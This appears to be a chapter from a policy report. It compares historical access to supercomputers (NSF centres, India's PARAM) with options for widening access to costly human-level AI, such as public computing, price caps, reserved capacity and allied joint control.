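Cheap computers did little to help scientists whose problems needed the fastest machine available. In 1982 the mathematician Peter Lax chaired a panel on this problem for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research. *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) includes a partial list of supercomputers installed or on order, 42 of them in the United States.

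| American owner | Supercomputers | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | 11 | Nuclear weapons |
| Other military and intelligence sites | 4 | Intelligence, oceanography |
| Other government-funded laboratories | 11 | Weather, aircraft, fusion, reactors |
| Companies | 12 | Oil, engineering, selling computer time |
| Universities | 4 | Research |

The universities had only recently got their machines, if they had any. No American campus had owned a CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, although researchers at several foreign universities could use one. Lax blamed this on NSF, which stopped paying for large campus computers in 1972, and on IBM, which ended its generous university discounts around the same time.

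The astrophysicist Larry Smarr described the results in "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities", a paper attached to the report. Some of his colleagues went to the weapons laboratories to use their computers, and many took jobs there. Others, including Smarr, went to the Max Planck Institute in Munich, which had an American-made Cray-1 reserved for physics and astrophysics. He later recalled a German colleague telling him that America was rich enough to keep an army in West Germany but was "mooching" off the Germans for computer time, according to SC18's *From Famine to Feast in Supercomputing*.

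Visits lasted from a few days to a few months. Smarr wrote that visitors often worked 100 hours a week and had little time to think, and that many couldn't look at their results until they got home. He cited "Teller's Rule", that the hardest problems in science need at least 100 hours on the fastest computer available. Hardly any visitor could get that much Cray time in a year.

A shortage of machines was only part of the problem. Lax found that some supercomputers were underused while leading scientists were pleading for time. A few service bureaus sold time on supercomputers, but most academics had no money for it and no fast network to reach them. Paying from an ordinary research grant left less for salaries.

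Scientists in a few fields had much better access because an agency had bought a computer for the whole field. More than 900 people from 80 institutions used the computers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in a year, many of them remotely. In 1983 the national computer centre for fusion research gave 5% of its time to other sciences, according to NERSC's *50 Years of Supercomputing for Science*.

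### The National Science Foundation centres

Lax recommended more supercomputers for researchers, fast networks to reach them, and training. According to *Supercomputers* (1986), a report the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress, NSF officials Bardon and Curtis then proposed in 1983 that the agency support up to ten centres within three years.

NSF first bought time on existing machines. *Report of the Task Force* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995) says that NSF provided over 5,000 hours to more than 200 projects. That is about 25 hours each, a quarter of what Teller's Rule required. NSF then asked Congress for $20 million for 1985 and received $41.46 million. That year it established four centres, at Princeton, Cornell, San Diego and Illinois, with Smarr in charge at Illinois. A fifth followed in Pittsburgh. Los Alamos had received the first Cray-1 in 1976, so most academics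 waited about nine years longer than the weapons designers.

The centres quickly widened access. Smarr cites an estimate of about 100 academic supercomputer users before 1985 and says the number grew roughly a hundredfold, to about 10,000, in five years (insideHPC, *Smarr on "the good, the bad, and the ugly" in the NSF supercomputer program*, 2009). Bement and colleagues give a somewhat lower figure of 7,000 to 8,000 users a year by the mid-1990s.

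Boards of scientists reviewed requests for time, so a researcher with a good project didn't have to outbid an oil company. But about 8% of users got 80% of the time, on average 46 times as much per person as the rest. Bement and colleagues thought this was right, because the centres existed for work that couldn't be done elsewhere. The centres helped people with smaller jobs move to desktop workstations, which were much cheaper and often gave an answer sooner because there was no queue. The number of users began to fall after 1992.

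Two outcomes were hard to foresee. The Princeton centre relied on a new computer from ETA, a company that failed, and NSF closed the centre. The Illinois centre produced Mosaic, a web browser that helped make the internet popular. A planner who allotted computer time only to projects with obvious value might never have supported Mosaic.

Even when there was money for machines, there weren't immediately enough people who could run them. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1986 that seven new government and university centres would be competing for very few experts. In *Retrospective on the Lax Report* (2025), Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues find that access has broadened since 1982 but gaps in training remain.

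### India, the Cray and PARAM

Other countries could buy a supercomputer only if the United States allowed it. In the mid-1980s India wanted a Cray X-MP to forecast the monsoon, on which its harvests depend. American officials worried that India would also use it to design nuclear weapons.

C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by the government centre that India set up in response, says that the United States refused the sale. But according to a news report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education, the American embassy said it had offered India a computer "relevant to its needs", though it wouldn't say whether this was weaker than the one India had requested. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says that the United States "grudgingly sold" India an X-MP of limited power. The computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi under strict conditions, and American security watched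 over it until 1994.

A second sale fell through. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a March 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, who found the $10 million machine sitting unwanted in Cray's Wisconsin factory. When computers improve this fast, a late permit can have much the same effect as a refusal.

UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, says the delays were a major reason India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer. C-DAC started work in 1988 with a target of a billion calculations a second. Its engineers used many ordinary processors working in parallel instead of a few very fast ones. They delivered the first machine, PARAM, in July 1991.

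Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that India's PARAM supercomputer took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, compared with up to 300 million for an advanced Cray. India spent about a quarter more than the price of one such Cray, but it could then build more machines. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*.

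PARAM was only a partial substitute for a Cray, because parallel computers reach their top speed only on programs written for them. Bement and colleagues note that this often takes extensive new coding. A weather forecaster with programs written for a Cray couldn't simply move them to PARAM.

American supporters of the restrictions also claimed success. Gary Milhollin, who ran a project against the spread of nuclear weapons, said that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. The restrictions did delay India by several years, but they also lost Cray a sale and helped create a competitor. It is much harder to judge whether they slowed India's weapons programme. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but nobody can say what it would have built with a faster computer.

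By the earlier estimate, human-level AI might stay expensive for between six months and four years. India took about three years to build PARAM after founding C-DAC, and it had been trying to buy a Cray for some time before that. A country that started building its own system only after being refused a purchase could easily finish when the expensive period was nearly over.

### Did the first users keep their lead?

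**Military users** probably gained a lead of years at most from their access to computers. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and computers helped with the design. The Soviet Union, which had fewer computers, tested a bomb of comparable design three years later. Spies and talented physicists may have mattered more than computers on both sides, so the three-year gap is only a rough guide to how much computers helped.

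**Commercial users** often had rivals with computers too. Lax reports that supercomputers helped to design a wing section with 40% less drag than earlier methods achieved. But Boeing used supercomputers for its 767 and Airbus for its A310, so neither gained much advantage over the other. A company without a supercomputer would still have had a serious problem.

**Computer makers** had the best chance of a lasting lead. IBM says its 700 series, which began with the 701, laid the foundation for its strength in large computers, a market it later dominated for decades. Being first didn't guarantee dominance, since Remington Rand delivered the UNIVAC before IBM delivered the 701. American supercomputer makers also faced strong competition by the mid-1980s, when three Japanese companies announced machines that appeared to be faster.

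### Why AI could be different

Early computers did arithmetic, which is a small part of most jobs. A human-level AI could do most office work, so its first owner could gain in many fields at once. Unlike ENIAC, it could also help design its successor. Three years was not long enough for American computers to produce a decisive lead in the 1950s, but the owner of an AI that speeds up AI research might gain much more in the same time.

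AI also spreads faster, because customers can rent a model over the internet and tell it what they want in ordinary language, without waiting for a machine to be delivered or needing a team of programmers. But the model's owner keeps more control than Cray did. An AI company can cut off a foreign customer in seconds, whereas a supercomputer in New Delhi could keep running if relations with Washington got worse.

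The largest difference between early computers and costly human-level AI is the reason access is expensive. Early computers did arithmetic far more cheaply than people, but the total bill was too large for many users. Service bureaus and time-sharing solved this by dividing the bill among many customers. AI companies already sell their models by the token, so dividing the bill further would help little. If AI work costs ten times as much per hour as a person's, buying only a minute of it doesn't change that ratio.

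The IBM 650 and the NSF centres are therefore more useful precedents than time-sharing. IBM reached nearly 2,000 customers by offering a weaker machine at a quarter of the rent, and NSF paid for access for researchers whom other users would always have outbid. The 650 arrived within two years, but the NSF funding took nine, which would be too slow for human-level AI if it stays expensive for four years or less.

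## What could widen access while running costs stay high?

Several governments already provide AI computing for researchers and small companies, so they wouldn't have to start from nothing, as NSF did with its supercomputer centres. But these programmes mainly supply chips, and users still need a model they have permission to run.

### Public research computing

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Terms for users |
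|---|---|---|---|
| US: National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for operations | Supplied by agencies, universities and companies | By application |
| UK: AI Research Resource (AIRR) | Over £1 billion to expand it by 2030 | 5,448 from Nvidia, 1,024 from Intel | Free, up to a limit per project |
| EU: AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | At least 25,000 planned at each site | None open yet |
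| India: IndiaAI Mission | ₹4,563 crore (about $500 million) for computing | Over 45,000 | About ₹65 (70 cents) per chip-hour |

**United States.** The NAIRR pilot has connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources since January 2024, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). A $35 million budget pays for a new operations centre, and GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the money can't be used to buy infrastructure. NSF says the pilot has over 25 private-sector partners. Researchers who depend on donated computing could lose it in a shortage, when donors most need their own chips.

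**Britain.** AIRR is free to researchers, start-ups and small firms, according to the science ministry, DSIT (2026), so taxpayers bear the cost. The limits on the first three awards below are from the official guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Details of the fourth, for companies backed by a £500 million state fund, are from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The last two columns show how long each award could run one copy of a human-level AI, assuming each chip is equivalent to an H100.

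| Award | Maximum chip-hours | Hours of a 100-stream copy | Hours of a 10,000-stream copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 2,100 | 21 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 4,300 | 43 |
| Innovator (closed in January) | 150,000 | 32,000 | 320 |
| Sovereign AI | 1 million | 210,000 | 2,100 |

If a copy needs 10,000 streams, the most generous award provides about one person-year of work. Isambard-AI, which has all the Nvidia chips, could run about 12 such copies at once if it did nothing else.

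India's government has struggled to find enough users for its AI chips. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government's programme had over 45,000 chips by June (Financial Express, *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 2026). By August it had granted 237 projects about 9.3 million chip-hours (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026), enough to keep all the chips busy for only about nine days, although the total may leave out a separate scheme for Indian foundation models.

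Cheap chips evidently don't help much without people who can use them and projects that need them. A human-level AI might attract more users because people could give it work in ordinary language.

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that India should spend more on data, because computing gets cheaper without public help. This is true of the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but chip rents rose sharply in 2026. India now plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new chips and give it to applicants as they need it. This protects researchers from a shortage, but taxpayers will overpay if rents fall.

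### What a billion dollars buys

A government could also buy AI work directly from a developer. At a running cost of $1,000 an hour, $1 billion pays for a million hours, or about 500 person-years of 2,000 hours each.

| Running cost per hour | Hours for $1 billion | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 500 |
| $100 | 10 million | 5,000 |
| $10 | 100 million | 50,000 |

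The same money would pay for about 4,200 person-years of engineering work at $120 an hour. Early public money therefore makes more sense for work that requires the AI itself, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or learning how schools and hospitals could use it.

Suppose the programme spreads its $1 billion evenly over four years, and the running cost starts at $1,000 and falls tenfold each year. It would buy 125 person-years in the first year, then 1,250, 12,500 and 125,000. About 90% of the help would arrive in the final year, when many users could pay for their own access. A small early budget for testing and a larger one later would probably serve the public better than a long contract at the first year's price.

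Grants help users afford access but don't add capacity. In the earlier auction, malaria researchers bid $300 an hour per copy, while copies sold for $18,000 an hour. The government would have to pay the difference of about $17,700 an hour for each copy, and each one the researchers got would leave one fewer for chip designers.

### Hosting open models at home

A country that runs an open model on its own chips doesn't need a foreign developer's permission to keep using it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that governments have the most control over models whose weights they hold, because no supplier can withdraw them. That is true of the version they already have, but they would still depend on someone else to release a better one, and most would have to import the chips.

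Whoever hosts a model pays for the hardware whether or not anyone uses it. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100 hardware ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending largely on how busy the chips were. A ministry with a few hundred occasional users could therefore pay far more per token than a commercial service. Matsuoka also points out that state-owned systems can charge users less than cost, which widens access but requires taxpayers to cover the difference.

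India recently unveiled three models that can run on computers with no internet connection. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.6 has a trillion. Models as small as EKA-1 may suit a hospital that can't send patient records abroad, but they probably won't match the first human-level systems. Larger open models would help more, but attackers could also run them without safeguards.

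### Buying computing with allies

Eighteen EU countries have agreed to jointly buy computing time from up to seven AI gigafactories, large data centres that companies would build and operate. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the EU would contribute up to €500 million to each of four medium sites and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones. National governments would match this, for a total of up to €10 billion. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the public bodies would act as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases should attract over €20 billion in private investment.

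Non-binding slides on the Polish government's website give a minimum of 75,000 chips for each medium site and 100,000 for each large one after expansion. If all seven sites reached those minimums with H100-equivalent chips, they would have 600,000 in total, enough to run nearly 1,300 of the 10,000-stream copies. Small countries that could not build such a fleet alone could use a share of it.

However, Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available so far, that the rest depends on a budget governments haven't agreed, and that some companies doubt there will be enough customers. The technical requirements split capacity evenly between training and inference, while industry experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% inference. A human-level AI that needed a lot of inference would widen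 this mismatch, and if operators couldn't change the split, the sites could run only about 640 copies.

The plan has also been delayed. The EU announced it in February 2025 and at one point expected to choose sites by the end of that year. The deadline for large sites has since moved from 12 November 2026 to 3 December and then to 30 December, and medium sites have until February 2027 (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026); El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). If contracts follow early in 2027 and construction takes the permitted 18 months, the first sites would open in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after the announcement.

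Joint buying mainly lowers the capacity barrier. It doesn't give buyers the right to use a developer's closed model, and in an emergency the country hosting a site might claim first use of the chips there. The chips would also still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*).

### A duty to serve customers on equal terms

Since 1887, American law has limited how far railways can favour some customers over others. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to sell to any customer who meets published conditions and to charge the same price for the same service. The rule would make it harder for the developer to refuse access to a start-up that competes with it or a researcher who has criticised it.

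Marciniak considers private control over a service most worrying when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to challenge those decisions. A sole supplier of human-level AI could meet all four conditions, though one of several competing chatbot companies probably wouldn't.

The duty costs the government little, but a badly written version could hurt poorer customers. If it required a single price, the students in the earlier example of price tiers would have no plan they could afford. A better rule would allow discounts for slower service or for groups such as students, as long as everyone in the group could get them.

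The rule would also need an exception for dangerous uses, and a developer could use it to exclude rivals. An independent body could hear appeals, but it would need to see the developer's reasons without revealing security details to an attacker. Unless the rule covers models kept for internal use, a developer could avoid it by not selling to anyone.

### Price caps

A price cap can widen access when a developer charges far more than a model costs to run and has idle chips. Suppose a copy costs $100 an hour to run and its only supplier charges $1,000. A cap of $200 would let many more customers buy time and still leave the supplier a profit. The supplier would earn less, however, and may invest less in the next model.

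During a shortage, a price cap mostly changes who profits. In the auction for 1,700 copies, if the price were capped at the $15,000 running cost, trading firms, drug companies and chip designers would ask for 2,000 copies. If the developer allocated the 1,700 by lottery, each group would get 85% of its request on average. The developer would lose $5.1 million an hour in revenue. Trading firms and drug companies would lose 165 copies to chip designers who valued them less, wasting about $2.1 million an hour by the bidders' own valuations.

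The hospitals, which bid $6,000, would still get nothing. A price cap low enough for them would make the developer lose $9,000 on every hour it sold, so the developer would rather use the copies itself or leave the chips idle. Subsidizing the hospitals would be more effective, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

### Reserving capacity for safety and public-interest work

Instead of controlling the price, a government could make a developer set aside a share of its capacity. This can lower all three barriers at once, because the reserved copies come with chips to run on and permission to use them, and the rule could also make them free to use.

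If the developer gave away 5% of its 1,700 copies, those 85 copies, running around the clock at human speed, would do the work of about 360 full-time staff, enough for a substantial research institute. At the auction price of $18,000 an hour, the developer would forgo about $13.4 billion a year. If the government paid the running cost of $15,000 an hour, the developer would forgo about $2.2 billion a year and taxpayers would pay about $11.2 billion.

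Someone also has to decide which projects qualify. A developer could favour friendly researchers, and a government could claim that its own administrative work is in the public interest. In India, 78 of the 190 projects approved by March belonged to government entities and 46 to start-ups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). It would be better to leave the decision to boards of independent scientists, like those that allotted time at the NSF centres.

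The case for wider access is particularly strong for safety research. Marciniak argues that universities need enough capacity to check companies' claims "without dependence on the firms being evaluated". A developer that can withdraw a critic's access has power over the results, so researchers would need guaranteed access for long enough to finish and publish their work.

### Should access spread early or stay with a few?

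People who fear unaccountable power have good reason to want access spread early. A company or government with sole access to human-level AI could use it to gain wealth, weaken its opponents and shape the rules for everyone else. Outsiders who get access two years later may be unable to undo this. Outsiders with early access can also find faults the owner missed and learn enough to take part in decisions about the technology. Promises to share the benefits are a poor substitute for early access, because whoever controls the system can break them.

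People who fear misuse have an equally serious reason to want few organisations to hold the weights, because one leak could make a terrible attack possible. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could yet reliably keep its weights from crime syndicates or insiders. If each organisation holding the weights had an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five holders and about 64% with 50. A strict regulator could also inspect five sites much more thoroughly than 50.

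Part of the conflict disappears if access means using a model without holding its weights. Five organisations could hold the weights and serve millions of people, while keeping logs and blocking dangerous requests. This wouldn't satisfy someone who fears those five organisations, which could cut people off or keep stronger versions for their own use.

The remaining disagreement depends largely on whether outsiders can control the holders. If courts, auditors and rival developers can stop an abuse of power, a few holders may be enough. If the government that oversees the holders is also their main customer, its oversight is much less reassuring. Several holders under different governments would provide a stronger check, but the weights could leak from more places.

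### Joint control with shared benefits

In a paper written in 2024 and posted online in 2025, Belfield proposed an American-led partnership of allied democracies and AI companies, meant to combine central control with wider benefits. Its members would pool money, chips, energy and staff at secure shared sites. They could be the countries and companies that already rely on each other to make chips, using, for example, Dutch manufacturing equipment and Taiwanese factories.

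Belfield compares this project with a private one and a purely national one. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. He ranks it second for security, behind a national project, because more countries would have access to its secrets, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

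Belfield's model for sharing is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that contributed more got earlier access and a larger role. The same rule for AI would help rich allies first and could leave poorer countries with nothing. Belfield would also create an international agency to monitor AI development and promote the sharing of research, access and benefits. A related agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Countries that refused this oversight would find it even harder to get enough computing capacity.

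One safeguard in the paper would give each partner in the group a veto over frontier training runs. Chips could start a run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic signature. If inference drives progress, a veto over training would not be enough, because one partner could secretly use 100,000 times the usual compute to run an approved model on a military problem. The veto would also have to cover very large inference jobs, and partners would need a quick way to approve urgent ones.

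Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if training on ever more compute stopped driving progress. High running costs would still give countries a reason to share chips, but the project would have to run models for its members' daily work as well as train them. Members would then need to agree on how many copies each gets, who waits when chips are short, and whether the United States can take the chips in an emergency.

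He suggests starting with a pilot project and investing more if it works. The partners could use the pilot to settle those rules with an existing model, when a dispute over a few hundred copies would do them much less harm.
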